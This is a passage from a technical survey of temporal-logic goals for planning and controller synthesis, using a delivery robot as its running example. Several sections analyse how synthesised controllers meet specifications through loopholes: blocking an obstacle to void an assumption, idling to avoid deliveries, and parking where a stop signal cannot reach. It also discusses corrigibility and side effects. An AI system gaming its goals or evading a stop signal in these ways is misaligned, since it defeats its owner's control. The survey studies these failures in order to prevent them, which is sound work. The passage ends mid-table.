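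Suppose the automaton accepts each time the robot reaches the Dock after visiting the Store. When the robot comes back from the Store, the action "return" can then lead to the Dock with "ok" or to the Dock without it. The planner can stop in the first case, but in the second it must still keep "ok" reachable, which it can only do by sending the robot out for another load. In reality "ok" never becomes true, so the robot keeps delivering forever.

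Patrizi and colleagues ran PRP, the 2012 planner that later served as a baseline for PACTL-XR, on the translated problems. They compared it with TLV, a symbolic synthesis tool to which they gave the same fairness assumption, and limited each run to 30 minutes.

| Problem | TLV | PRP |
|---|---|---|
| Lift that answers every call | up to 5 floors | up to 7 floors |
| Robot that patrols rooms until it finds Waldo | 3,500 rooms in 1,789 seconds | 4,000 rooms in 6.8 seconds |
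| Clerk who serves every customer | 3 packages in 265 seconds | 20 packages in under 0.25 seconds |

The PRP figures are for the better of two ways of encoding the automaton. The encoding that worked best on the clerk problem ran out of memory on the lift problem with five floors.

The method can't handle FG hall, because no deterministic Büchi automaton accepts exactly the executions that satisfy it. The shuttle goal includes FG hall only so that a robot whose creeps fail forever still satisfies the goal. If the owner assumes fairness, she can drop FG hall and use GF store ∧ GF dock.

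The fairness assumption has to be stronger than the one Patrizi and colleagues state, however. They assume that if the robot performs an action infinitely often in the same domain state, each outcome occurs infinitely often. Under this assumption, they claim that their translation gives a correct plan for every goal with a deterministic Büchi automaton. This counterexample uses the delivery domain:

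```
GF(store ∧ X(hall ∧ X store))
```

The goal requires that, infinitely often, the robot leaves the Store and gets back in on its first attempt. Consider the plan in which the robot always creeps when it is in the Hall and exits when it is in the Store. This plan solves the translated problem, because it is always possible that the next first attempt will succeed. But suppose that after every exit the first creep fails and the second succeeds. Both outcomes occur infinitely often in the Hall, so the execution is fair, yet it violates the goal.

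The mistake is similar to the one D'Ippolito and colleagues illustrated with two coins. Fairness has to apply to each combination of domain state and automaton state, so that attempts made immediately after an exit also succeed infinitely often. This is true with probability one if outcomes are random and independent with fixed probabilities. A storeroom door that jams whenever someone has just used it would violate this fairness assumption.

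### Best-effort strategies

Without any assumption about fairness, the planner may find that no strong plan exists and return nothing. A best-effort strategy gives the robot something to do in this case. De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu define such strategies for LTLf goals by comparing how they fare against different environments. An environment strategy determines the outcome of each action, given all the actions so far. The definition has three parts:

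- One strategy dominates another if it meets the goal against every environment strategy against which the other does.
- It strictly dominates the other if it also meets the goal against at least one environment strategy that defeats the other.
- A strategy is best-effort if no strategy strictly dominates it.

If a strong plan exists, the best-effort strategies are exactly the strong plans. If none exists, there is still at least one best-effort strategy. This needs proof, because there are infinitely many strategies and each might be strictly dominated by another. De Giacomo and colleagues prove it by giving each strategy a value at every history that can arise under it. The value is +1 if the strategy is sure to meet the goal from there, −1 if it is sure to miss it, and 0 if the outcome depends on the environment. They show that a strategy is best-effort if and only if, at every such history,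 it achieves the highest value that any strategy could.

With only three values, improvement can't go on forever at any one history. A planner can also construct a best-effort strategy directly:

1. It runs the goal's automaton alongside the domain and finds the pairs from which the robot can force success. There the robot follows a winning strategy.
2. It finds the remaining pairs from which the robot can succeed if the environment cooperates. There the robot takes the next step along a route to success.
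3. Everywhere else the goal is out of reach, so any available action will do.

For the goal F store, creeping once and then idling is not a best-effort strategy. After the creep fails, the strategy's value is −1, although creeping again would make it 0. A best-effort strategy must keep trying as long as the robot can still succeed. But "leave, rush, stay" is a best-effort strategy too, because creeping doesn't dominate rushing: in some environments rush would work and creep would always fail.

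Adding G ¬stuck to the goal doesn't exclude the rushing plan, because the plan still meets the goal in those environments. A strong cyclic plan guarantees that the Store stays reachable until the robot gets there, but best-effort synthesis cannot require this. Baral and Zhao's three-part goal "try your best" does rule out rushing when creep is available, because it requires a strong cyclic plan wherever one exists.

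De Giacomo and colleagues tested their method on a robot that assembles blocks while a person may move them. The person can always undo the robot's work, so there is no strong plan. In one execution, the person helps at first, and the robot does nothing for a turn. The person then takes a block away, the robot puts it back, and they eventually complete an arch. A best-effort strategy allows the idle turn because the robot could still succeed afterwards.

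Computing a best-effort strategy took 10 to 15 per cent longer than computing one that works only if the person cooperates. The search for a strong plan, which always failed, took 20 to 25 per cent less time than the other two computations. The overhead of computing best-effort strategies is modest, but all the benchmarks came from this one domain.

The representation of the domain mattered much more. With one object, an earlier method, which describes the whole domain by an LTLf formula, could handle at most six locations within 20 minutes, while the new method could handle 1,000. With six objects, the new method could handle only 10 locations, because each additional object both lengthens the goal and enlarges the domain.

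### A language for trying and failing

CTL planners had already run into the problem of a robot that gives up too soon. The goal EF store accepts a plan that creeps once and idles if the creep fails, because the Store is reachable on one execution. An owner might try to specify what the robot should do after a failure:

```
EF store ∧ AG(¬EF store → AF dock)
```

She intends this to mean "try to reach the Store, and if that becomes impossible, come back to the Dock". But EF refers to the plan's own executions, so a plan can make EF store false by not trying again. A robot can satisfy the formula by creeping once and, if that fails, driving back and forth between the Hall and the Dock forever.

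Lago, Pistore and Traverso (2002), in *Planning with a Language for Extended Goals*, proposed a language for such intentions, called EaGLe. It replaces temporal operators and quantifiers with the following constructs:

| Goal | Meaning |
|---|---|
| DoReach p | reach p whatever the outcomes |
| TryReach p | do everything possible to reach p |
| DoMaint p | keep p true whatever the outcomes |
| TryMaint p | do everything possible to keep p true |
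| g And h | achieve both g and h |
| g Then h | achieve g, then pursue h |
| g Fail h | pursue g, and switch to h if g fails |
| Repeat g | achieve g again and again until it fails |

The owner's goal is now `TryReach store Fail DoReach dock`. Its meaning depends on when each part succeeds or fails during an execution. TryReach store succeeds when the robot enters the Store. It fails only when the robot enters a state from which it can no longer reach the Store, and then DoReach dock takes over. A failed creep leaves the robot in the Hall, where TryReach store has neither succeeded nor failed, so the robot must keep trying. The plan can't use rush, because rush could leave the robot in Stuck, where it would have to reach the Dock but couldn't.

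A plan's contexts record which subgoal the robot is pursuing, as in the planner for CTL goals. Lago and colleagues implemented a planning algorithm for EaGLe and tested it on a domain whose size they could vary.

EaGLe can't directly express the goal "never lose the way back". DoMaint takes a condition on single states, such as ¬stuck, but whether a way back exists depends on what could happen next. A planner would first have to label the states from which the robot can return. EaGLe also can't require that a particular execution be possible, as E FG hall does. Its semantics differs radically from those of LTL and CTL, so results about those logics don't automatically apply to it. As late as 2006, nobody had published a formal comparison with CTL. π-CTL*, which Baral and Zhao introduced in 2004, can also express fallback goals, and its semantics stays close to that of CTL*.

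### Goals that need an existential quantifier

LTL or LTLf can express almost everything on lists of common goals. In their work on pure-past goals, De Giacomo and colleagues give an LTLf formula for each of seven operators from PDDL3, a version of PDDL with constraints on the course of a plan, and 14 templates from DECLARE, a language for describing business processes. Typical examples are "a must happen before b" and "every a must lead to b".

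In *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (2019), the best-known survey for robots, Menghi and colleagues derived 22 patterns from 245 mission requirements in the robotics literature. The patterns include visiting places in a given order, patrolling them forever and avoiding others. Templates for them are available in LTL.

This is weaker evidence against existential goals than it seems. PDDL3 extends a language for mostly deterministic planning, where a plan has a single execution and path quantifiers make no difference. DECLARE constrains individual runs of a business process, so it doesn't need statements about runs that didn't happen. Roboticists who planned to use an LTL tool also had little reason to write a requirement the tool couldn't accept.

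Existential requirements arise when something should remain possible throughout a mission. Tripakis's example is that a system can recover from any fault, and Pereira's is that a vacuum cleaner can always reach a charging station. Such requirements are usually side conditions on an otherwise linear mission, just as AG EF store is one half of the shuttle goal.

Many such conditions don't need a branching-time planner. If the domain only has to contain a way back, the condition becomes the LTL goal G returnable, where "returnable" labels the states from which a way back exists. If the plan itself must keep the Store reachable, the owner can ask for GF store on all fair executions. On a finite execution structure, this goal is equivalent to AG EF store, provided that fairness applies to every combination of state and context.

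Neither replacement works if the goal is for something to be possible but not inevitable. For example, Emerson and Halpern's terminal process must be able to receive a keystroke, but it must also be able to wait forever for one.

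## How a plan can meet its goal and still be wrong

Whichever logic the owner writes her goal in, a correct planner gives her a conditional guarantee. The plan satisfies the formula if:

- the domain is right about the initial state, the available actions and their possible outcomes;
- the propositions track the facts, so that store is true exactly when the robot is in the Store;
- the robot carries out the plan as built, taking the prescribed action in each state and updating its context correctly.

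*Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (Aminof et al.) treats the domain as an assumption that the environment responds as described, as long as the agent respects the preconditions of its actions. An owner who relies on retries eventually succeeding also needs to assume fairness.

How accurate the domain has to be depends on the path quantifiers in the goal. For an LTL goal, the domain must include every outcome that can really occur. Extra outcomes are harmless, because removing executions can't make a true LTL formula false. For an existential requirement such as EF store, the outcomes that lead to the Store must really be possible. AG EF store requires both conditions. Suppose someone has welded the storeroom door shut without telling the owner. The robot follows the two-context plan and creeps in the Hall forever. This satisfies the first half of the shuttle goal, A(FG hall ∨ (GF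 store ∧ GF dock)), but AG EF store is false in the real building, although the planner proved it for the domain it was given.

### The wrong formula

All these conditions can hold while the formula fails to express what the owner wants. One of Akintunde's goals for the Gripper domain is to get all the balls to room B and keep the right gripper free from then on. He writes it as:

```
EF goal ∧ EG free(right)
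```

Each E may refer to a different execution. In one, the robot carries the balls to room B with both grippers. In another, it drives back and forth between the rooms and never picks anything up. The first makes EF goal true and the second makes EG free(right) true, so the conjunction is true even if no execution does both. The second half also applies from the start, not from the moment when the robot reaches the goal. The correct formula is:

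```
EF(goal ∧ EG free(right))
```

Here the robot must reach a state where the goal is true and from which the right gripper can stay free forever.

The mistake is harmless in the original domain. When all the balls are lying in room B, both grippers are empty and can stay empty, so any execution that reaches the goal can continue in the intended way. But if the goal also required the right gripper to end up holding a flag, no state could satisfy both goal and free(right), so the correct formula would be false. The mistaken formula would still be true, since one execution picks up the flag and another leaves the gripper empty.

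Akintunde's tool evaluates goals on the whole domain. If a planner instead evaluated the same formula on the execution structure of a deterministic plan, the formula would be too strict. Such a plan has only one execution, so the formula would require the right gripper to stay free throughout, even while the robot is moving the balls. With four balls, the robot would have to carry them one at a time, taking 15 actions instead of 11.

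### The wrong model

Akintunde also tried planning for two robots in the blocks world, with four blocks on a table and the goal of stacking them in a tower. In one encoding, each robot was a separate agent and both could act at the same time. After about nine seconds, the tool printed a plan in which both robots pick up block B, both stack it, both pick up block C, and so on.

The plan is correct for the model. Picking up a block has the same preconditions for both robots, and the domain has no rule that prevents one robot from picking up a block while the other does. A domain for one robot doesn't need such a rule, because no other robot can act at the same time.

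Another plan for two robots contains four actions in which a robot stacks a block on top of that same block. Akintunde comments only that some of the actions don't make direct progress towards the goal. The model includes these actions because the compiler combines objects of the right type without checking that they are different. He also tried to represent the combined effects of simultaneous actions explicitly, but then even very simple problems took an unreasonable amount of time.

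A model can also contain errors that appear only on a physical robot. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (Maoz and Ringert, 2016) describes the synthesis of controllers for a small forklift that had to carry cargo between stations. GR(1) is a fragment of LTL whose specifications have the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the system meets these guarantees". The assumptions and guarantees may restrict single steps or require something to happen infinitely often, and synthesis takes only polynomial time in the number of states.

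An early version of the specification assumed that turning would always clear the distance sensor's view. Maoz and Ringert inspected the controller and found nothing wrong. When they ran it on the real forklift robot, the robot drove into a corner of the room, turned 90 degrees to face another wall, and stopped.

False sensor readings caused worse problems. The specification assumed that the station sensor's reading would not change while the forklift was standing still. Once, the sensor reported a station that wasn't there, so the forklift stopped to drop its cargo. The sensor then reported no station, which violated the assumption, and the forklift went into an endless loop of stopping. The specification also assumed that there would be at most two low obstacles between stations. When an unsteady distance reading made the controller count more than two, the forklift drove forward and no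 longer stopped for obstacles.

The controller still met its specification, because an implication is true whenever its first part is false. Once the environment has violated an assumption, any behaviour satisfies the formula, so the synthesis algorithm need not choose sensible actions for that case. Even the guarantee not to run into obstacles no longer applied, because of a misreading.

A correct controller could also fail if the forklift moved through its steps too quickly. One version waited two seconds after each step so that the motors could finish. Without the wait, the forklift ran over cargo it should have lifted. It also started to drop cargo at a station but finished only after driving away, then detected the falling cargo as an obstacle.

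Later work tries to repair the specification when observed behaviour violates its assumptions. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) lets the repair process change assumptions about what the robot's skills achieve, but not hard assumptions about how its environment works. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) adds newly observed behaviour to the assumptions and, where necessary, weakens the guarantees until a controller can meet the specification again. In its experiments, this method consistently outperformed simply dropping the violated assumptions and the guarantees that had become unachievable. But the new controller may guarantee less than the old one, so someone still has to decide whether the remaining guarantees are good enough.

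### Meeting a goal by blocking its assumption

The first half of the shuttle goal excuses the robot from delivering if it stays in the Hall forever. The owner included the exception for a robot whose creeps keep failing, but "leave, idle" uses it too. The formula can also be written as an implication:

```
A(GF ¬hall → (GF store ∧ GF dock))
```

The goal says that if the robot is outside the Hall infinitely often (GF ¬hall), it must visit both places infinitely often. The owner assumes that luck decides whether GF ¬hall holds, but the robot can make it false by idling in the Hall forever. The plan then meets the goal without the repeated visits the owner wanted. Adding AG EF store rules this out, because it requires that the robot always still be able to reach the store under the plan.

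Synthesis tools regularly return such solutions. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, give the example of a robot and a moving obstacle in a maze with three columns and two rows. Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so the rows connect only through the middle column. The robot must visit the upper left and lower right corners infinitely often. An obstacle that stayed in the middle would make this impossible, so the specification assumes that the obstacle visits the other two corners infinitely often.

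The robot could wait for the obstacle to pass and then cross. The synthesis tool slugs instead produced a strategy in which the robot enters the lower left corner as soon as it is free and stays there. The obstacle can no longer visit that corner, so the assumption is false and the robot has no further obligations. If the obstacle doesn't move at the start, the robot parks in the middle passage, which also makes the assumption false.

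Majumdar and colleagues also require strategies to be non-conflicting, meaning that after any finite beginning of an execution, the environment must still be able to act to meet its assumptions. For a single assumption GF q, this requirement is the formula AG EF q on the execution structure. In the delivery example, q is ¬hall, so the requirement is AG EF ¬hall, which "leave, idle" violates.

Given the first half of the shuttle goal, this requirement is equivalent to the owner's AG EF store. If the robot can always get out of the Hall, then from any point there is an execution on which it is outside infinitely often. The first half of the goal requires that execution to visit the Store. Conversely, if the robot can always reach the Store, it can always get out of the Hall, because the Store is outside the Hall.

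Ordinary GR(1) synthesis uses three nested fixpoints, and the algorithm of Majumdar and colleagues uses four. Both take time quadratic in the number of states. On larger versions of the maze, they produced the following controllers:

| Columns × rows | Ordinary algorithm | Non-conflicting algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 second | 46 states, under 1 second |
| 3 × 10 | 34 states, under 1 second | 1,401 states, 8 seconds |
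| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 seconds | 5,799 states, 201 seconds |
| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 second | 14,259 states, 32 seconds |

Every controller from the ordinary algorithm blocked the obstacle, and these controllers were small because blocking is simpler than doing the task. Majumdar and colleagues then let the obstacle move two steps at a time and jump over the robot, so blocking no longer worked. The ordinary algorithm's controller for the 3 × 20 maze grew from 64 states to 3,926, much closer to the other algorithm's 6,000. Searching for the smallest controller first would therefore make the problem worse.

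An early forklift controller met its specification in a similar way. The specification assumed that whenever the forklift drove forward, it would eventually leave the station, even if it didn't keep driving. In some cases, the synthesised controller drove the forklift forward, detected that it was still at the station, and stopped it forever. The environment could then never fulfil the assumption, because the station reading couldn't change while the forklift stood still. Maoz and Ringert found the reason because their tool labelled each transition with the part of the specification it served, and this controller had only 80 states. The final controllers had about 3,000, too many to inspect by hand.

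### Better assumptions

Restricting what counts as an assumption can also prevent these solutions. Aminof and colleagues accept a formula as an assumption only if the environment has a strategy that makes it true whatever the agent does. GF ¬hall fails this test because no environment can get an idling robot out of the Hall. The assumption about the obstacle in the maze also fails, because the robot can block the obstacle's path.

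The formula GF creep → GF store passes the test. The environment can make it true by letting every creep succeed, and a robot that never creeps also makes it true. The LTL version of the owner's goal uses this assumption, so idling doesn't excuse the robot from delivering. Checking whether an LTL formula passes the test is 2EXPTIME-complete, as hard as LTL synthesis.

An assumption can pass this test and still be too strong. Suppose the owner assumes G(creep → X store), meaning that creep always works. The environment could make this true, but a planner that relies on it may return a plan with no instructions for a failed creep. *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis* (2023) also requires an assumption to be permissive, meaning that it allows every execution that satisfies the goal. The owner's assumption isn't permissive, because it excludes executions in which creep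 fails once and the robot then delivers forever. GF creep → GF store is permissive, because any execution with infinitely many visits to the Store satisfies it.

These tests check how the assumption, the goal and the model relate logically. They can't establish that a real storeroom door opens often enough. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* warns that engineers may choose assumptions mainly because they make a controller possible, rather than because they describe the real environment.

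Non-conflictingness also depends on the model. Majumdar and colleagues point out that non-conflictingness treats the environment as maximally flexible. In their maze, the obstacle may have to move to exactly the corner the robot has left open. If the obstacle must first go back to another corner to recharge its battery, and the model omits this, the robot may still block the obstacle.

### Harm that the goal doesn't mention

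A plan can also reach its goal without exploiting any loophole, yet damage something that the formula leaves out. The goal AF store doesn't restrict what the robot does to the Hall on its way. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) define a side effect as any change a plan makes that the goal didn't explicitly prescribe. They suggest that planning researchers had overlooked the problem because people usually design planning domains by hand for one task, often without the symbols to describe side effects. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) argues that incomplete goals may become an important problem for future planners that learn their domains from data.

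The simplest remedy is to choose the plan that changes the fewest facts, but this gives a broken vase and a moved chair the same weight. Klassen and colleagues focus on changes that limit what other agents can do. They distinguish two kinds of harm:

- A goal side effect occurs if another agent could have reached some goal before the plan and can't reach it afterwards.
- A policy side effect occurs if the other agent's own way of reaching a goal no longer works, even if a different way would.

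In their example, a robot truck must drive to a factory, but it leaks oil on every cell it touches, and animals can't enter oily cells. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. The direct route blocks all three goals. The truck can clean up to three cells, and on another route it cleans some of the cells behind it, which leaves the tree and the fountain reachable but not the wood. The raccoon has to take a different path than it had planned, so this plan has one goal side effect and two policy side effects.

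Klassen and colleagues extend the planning problem to find a plan that blocks as few goals as possible. After the truck reaches the factory, the planner saves a copy of the state and works through a list of possible future goals. For each goal, it either finds a plan for the agent concerned or adds a penalty, then restores the saved state before considering the next goal. The solution with the lowest total penalty begins with the truck plan that blocks the fewest goals. If each goal's penalty is the probability that an agent will pursue it next, this truck plan maximises the chance that the next agent can achieve its goal.

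They tested the method on twelve problems, two of which are copies of a third with irrelevant objects added. Leaving out the copies, the results add up as follows:

| Type of plan | Other agents' plans blocked, out of 52 | Other agents' goals blocked, out of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40 | 6 |
| Fewest changed facts | 33 | 4 |
| Fewest blocked plans | 11 | not reported |
| Fewest blocked goals | not reported | 1 |

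Making few changes is a poor way to preserve others' options. In one problem, the plan with the fewest changes blocked a goal that the ordinary plan left open. The evidence is stronger for plans than for goals, because ordinary planning blocked no goals in most of the problems. Avoiding side effects also took much longer. The ordinary planner needed about half a second per problem, while finding a plan that blocks the fewest goals took 14 to 97 seconds, not counting the time to build the extended problem.

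Like any other planner, the method depends on its model, so it can protect a vase only if some proposition records whether the vase is broken. It also protects only the goals on the list. Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot might disrupt other goals to preserve the listed ones, and that someone could reverse the method to restrict other agents on purpose. The other agents have to wait until the robot has finished, and the method covers only what they can do next, not longer sequences of goals.

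*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) extends the concern to what other agents know or believe. If the delivery robot puts goods on a different shelf, for example, a clerk could still fetch them but may not know where to look.

Research on reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, uses related ideas. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes penalties for actions that make desirable states unreachable or greatly change how well the agent could pursue other objectives. The paper's own method adjusts the strength of the penalty during operation and gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur. Most of these methods preserve the agent's own abilities. Klassen and colleagues object that a tall robot can put a tool on a high shelf without losing any ability itself, even though shorter agents can no longer reach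 the tool.

Preserving options can also lead an agent to interfere with other people. Suppose a cleaner may lock the storeroom at night, and the robot can prevent this by wedging the door open. A plan that leaves the door alone violates AG EF store because the cleaner locks it on some execution, so the robot has to wedge it open. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) avoids such incentives by counting only tasks that would have remained possible if the agent had followed a default course, such as doing nothing. The delivery owner could instead write AG(locked ∨ EF store), which allows the storeroom to be unreachable while the door is locked. But if the robot can lock the door itself, this exception gives it another way to stop delivering.

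### Keeping a stop state reachable

An owner who worries about wrong goals and wrong models may want a way to switch the robot off. Suppose the delivery robot has another action, halt, which always leads to a state called Off, where it remains. The proposition stop is true only in Off. The owner can send a stop signal by remote control, and the proposition told is true whenever the robot receives it. The robot can receive the signal in the Dock or the Hall but not in the Store, whose walls are too thick.

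She might require AG EF stop, so that a stop state is always reachable. This goal rules out plans that could leave the robot unable ever to return to Off. For instance, a plan that rushes is unacceptable if the robot can't halt in Stuck.

But AG EF stop leaves out the signal. Suppose a robot follows the two-context plan and halts only when a creep fails. From every point before Off, the next creep can fail and halt the robot, so the plan satisfies AG EF stop. If the creeps keep working, though, the robot delivers forever, however often the owner presses the button. Stopping is possible at all only because creep can fail in the model. If EF ranges over the domain rather than the plan, the requirement is even weaker, because it is met if some other plan could halt the robot.

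To make the robot obey the signal, she needs a response formula:

```
AG(told → AF stop)
```

Whenever the robot receives the signal, every execution from that point must reach Off, but there is no deadline, so the robot may make several more deliveries first. AG(told → AX stop) instead requires the robot to be in Off after the next step.

Neither formula has any effect if the signal never arrives. A robot that drives to the Store and parks there satisfies both, because the remote control doesn't work behind the storeroom's walls. This is the same escape as blocking an assumption, and an existential requirement can close it:

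```
AG(told → AX stop) ∧ AG(stop ∨ EX told)
```

The second part means that unless the robot is already off, the signal might reach it at the next step. The robot is allowed to enter the Store, since it can pick up the signal in the Hall as soon as it leaves, but it must not stay there. Together, the two parts imply AG EF stop, because at any point the robot is either off or might receive the signal at the next step, and then it must halt.

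| Requirement | A plan that satisfies it without giving the owner control |
|---|---|
| AG EF stop | ignore the signal and halt only when a creep fails |
| AG(told → AF stop) | make several more deliveries before halting |
| AG(told → AX stop) | park in the Store, out of reach of the signal |

The stop requirement also has to fit the rest of the goal. In Off, the robot can't reach the Store, so no plan that obeys the signal can satisfy the original shuttle goal. The owner might excuse the robot from delivering on executions where it stops, but then it could halt immediately and satisfy the goal without being told to. The exception has to name the signal:

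```
A(F told ∨ FG hall ∨ (GF store ∧ GF dock)) ∧ AG(told ∨ stop ∨ EF store)
```

A robot that halts without a signal violates the first part, because on some execution the signal never comes. Maoz and Ringert use the same kind of exception for their forklift. Its main goal is to drop cargo infinitely often unless, infinitely often, someone presses the emergency button or a low obstacle is in the way. Their formula for the button is:

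```
G(emgOff → (stopping ∧ lift=NIL))
```

While the button reads as pressed, both drive motors must stop and the fork must not move. The exception is safe only if the robot can't press its own button. If driving into a wall could press it, a controller might drive into one to avoid its deliveries.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* links preserving people's ability to intervene to research on corrigibility, which ranks this above even the agent's current objective. A formal goal can make this priority strict, because a plan that violates the stop formula is not a solution, however many extra deliveries it makes.

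The formula still constrains only the propositions in the model. If the receiver is broken, the proposition told stays false when the owner presses the button, and a robot that keeps driving satisfies the formula. On the forklift that waits two seconds between steps, the controller may miss a short press unless the button stays down until the next reading. The proposition stop may also describe less than the owner wants. A forklift whose wheels have stopped can still crush something with its fork, so the formula has to mention the lift. Even switching off every motor may not make the robot safe if it is on a slope or in front of a fire exit.

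## Writing goals for present-day agents

The delivery owner needed several attempts to write a stop requirement that her robot couldn't evade, even though the domain had only five states. Agents built on language models work in far larger domains, such as databases, websites and code repositories, and most of the people who instruct them have never seen a temporal formula. For a formal goal to control such an agent, someone has to write the right formula, and some mechanism has to make the agent comply with it.

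### How well people read and write temporal formulas

Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, describe an online tutor that asks users to pick the formula that matches an English sentence, or to decide whether an execution satisfies a formula. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, and 23 per cent of the answers were wrong. The wrong answers most often matched these misunderstandings:

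| Misunderstanding | Share of wrong answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming a G that isn't there | 29% | writing G(x → y) for G(x → G y) |
| Assuming some other unstated condition | 24% | writing x ∧ FG ¬x for x U G ¬x |
| Adding or confusing F, G and U | 19% | writing (G x) U y for x U y |

If the delivery owner leaves the AG out of AG(told → AF stop), the formula applies only at the start. If she isn't pressing the button then, the robot can ignore every later press. If she writes (G hall) U store for a robot waiting in the Hall, she asks it to stay in the Hall forever and also to reach the Store.

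Picking a formula from a list is easier than writing one. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked logic students and researchers to translate from English to linear temporal logic (LTL) and back. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues repeated the exercise with other groups in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. Most of these participants also had to work with LTLf, the version of LTL for executions that end.

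| Group | People | Wrong when reading | Wrong when writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic students, 2021 | 57 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers who knew some LTL, 2021 | 29 | 15% | 28% |
| Logic students, 2022 | 11 | 24% | 47% |
| Students of autonomous agents, 2023 | 22 | 16% | 21% |
| Students of autonomous agents, 2024 | 18 | 16% | 25% |
| Mostly attendees of a symposium on finite-trace logics, 2023 | 24 | 20% | 34% |
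| Embedded-systems students before a lecture on LTL | 31 | 48% | 66% |
| Embedded-systems students after the lecture | 24 | 39% | 63% |

The groups answered different questions, so small differences between rows mean little. But every group made more mistakes writing formulas than reading them, and the author of a goal has to write them. One question was about the meaning of G X red in both logics. In LTL, it means that red is true from the second state onward, but in LTLf no execution satisfies it, because the last state has no next state.

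People also misjudge what a logic can express. In the first round of the 2022 study, participants wrongly claimed in four answers that an English sentence had no LTL translation. Someone who makes this mistake may choose CTL* for a goal that doesn't need it.

Specialists make such errors in print. Prasad and colleagues give an example of a misunderstanding in which a user expects F x to behave like (¬x) U x. The user is right, because if x is ever true, there is a first time it is true, and x is false before then. Greenman and colleagues call (G red) U ¬red unsatisfiable, but it is true whenever red is off at the start. They began their research after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL at a colloquium and nobody in the audience noticed.

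### Judging what a formula permits

An owner who can read a formula still has to decide whether every behaviour it permits is acceptable. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested this with 62 people, some of whom knew formal methods. The formulas were in signal temporal logic (STL), which adds numerical measurements and time limits to the operators of LTL. Each participant saw 30 pairs of a map and a formula, and had to decide for each pair whether every motion plan that satisfied the formula would win a simple game of capture the flag, whether some could lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it.

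Participants answered 45 per cent of the questions correctly on average. Half of the test cases were valid, meaning that every permitted plan would win, so a participant who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants did lean towards "valid", as they were usually right about valid formulas but usually missed that a formula allowed a loss.

Siu and his co-authors suggest that participants may have stopped after finding one winning plan, which in CTL* terms answers a question about E (some path) when the task was about A (all paths). Replacing the symbols with indented English text or a decision tree made no significant difference. The 13 participants who knew formal methods tended to score somewhat higher, but they were as confident when wrong as when right.

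In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve the results by making people work through examples. In two of their three groups, participants had to draw three winning routes that satisfied the formula before approving it, or one losing route before rejecting it. In one of these two groups, software also rejected routes that violated the formula.

| Group | Right answers | Average time |
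|---|---|---|
| No routes required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Routes, unchecked | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Routes, checked by software | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Guessing would have given 50 per cent, because this experiment offered two possible answers. The 2023 experiment offered three, so the higher scores here don't show progress. Drawing winning routes may have distracted participants from the losing ones. When a formula allowed a loss, participants who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn routes that satisfied it.

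Both experiments used an artificial game, a single session and many novices, so they don't measure how a trained engineer would do with a familiar robot. But the participants had an easier task than most owners, since the experimenters told them exactly what counted as winning.

One participant in the 2024 study found a better method, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and checking whether the formula would prevent it. A model checker does the same when it searches for a counterexample, so software could look for the bad cases and leave the person to judge them.

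*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a program that tries to identify the LTLf formula a user has in mind. It keeps a set of candidate formulas and asks about executions that some of them accept and others reject. Suppose the user wants the robot to "go to the Store and come back to the Dock", and the candidates are F store ∧ F dock and F(store ∧ F dock). The program could ask whether the execution Dock, Hall, Store is acceptable. The first formula accepts it, because the robot was in the Dock at the start. If the user rejects it, only the second formula remains.

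The experiments include 20 target formulas over three propositions, and the program can also take hints in English, some of which are wrong. But the program cannot learn that the owner wants AG EF dock by asking about single executions, because that goal also depends on what else could have happened. To learn a branching goal, it would have to show the owner whole plans, including what happens when an action fails. The experiments with people also used only linear-time logics, so they don't show how well people handle path quantifiers.

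### Translating English into temporal logic

Many developers would rather have a language model write the formula. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) reports that large language models are now the most common approach and outperform earlier neural translators on shared benchmarks. Some systems instead classify an instruction as one of several known patterns and fill in the details. Others run on local models with at most 14 billion parameters, so a robot doesn't have to send its instructions to a remote server.

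Researchers measure accuracy in several ways, which can give very different scores. The weakest test checks only whether the output is a well-formed formula. Comparing its text with a reference formula is too strict, because formulas with different text, such as ¬F stuck and G ¬stuck, can mean the same thing. A semantic test checks whether the output φ and the reference ψ are equivalent. For LTL, a solver can decide this by checking whether any execution satisfies φ ∧ ¬ψ or ψ ∧ ¬φ. Researchers can also compare the formulas on sample executions, but formulas that are not equivalent may agree on every sample.

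Even a semantic test can leave out part of the task. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) found that translators had near-perfect scores on existing benchmarks, but that these scores measured only logical structure and not grounding, which links the words in a sentence to the propositions of a particular domain. For "fetch the parcel from the back room, then wait by the ramp", a translator must produce the form F(p ∧ F q) and also identify p as "store" and q as "dock". The paper's own benchmark has three domains and thousands of specifications, and it includes the correct result after each step so that researchers can see where a translation went wrong.

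*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) shows how much grounding matters. It gives each translator a requirement and a list of available propositions, then counts how often the output is equivalent to the reference.

| Translator | Equivalent to the reference |
|---|---|
| Lang2LTL | 2.1% |
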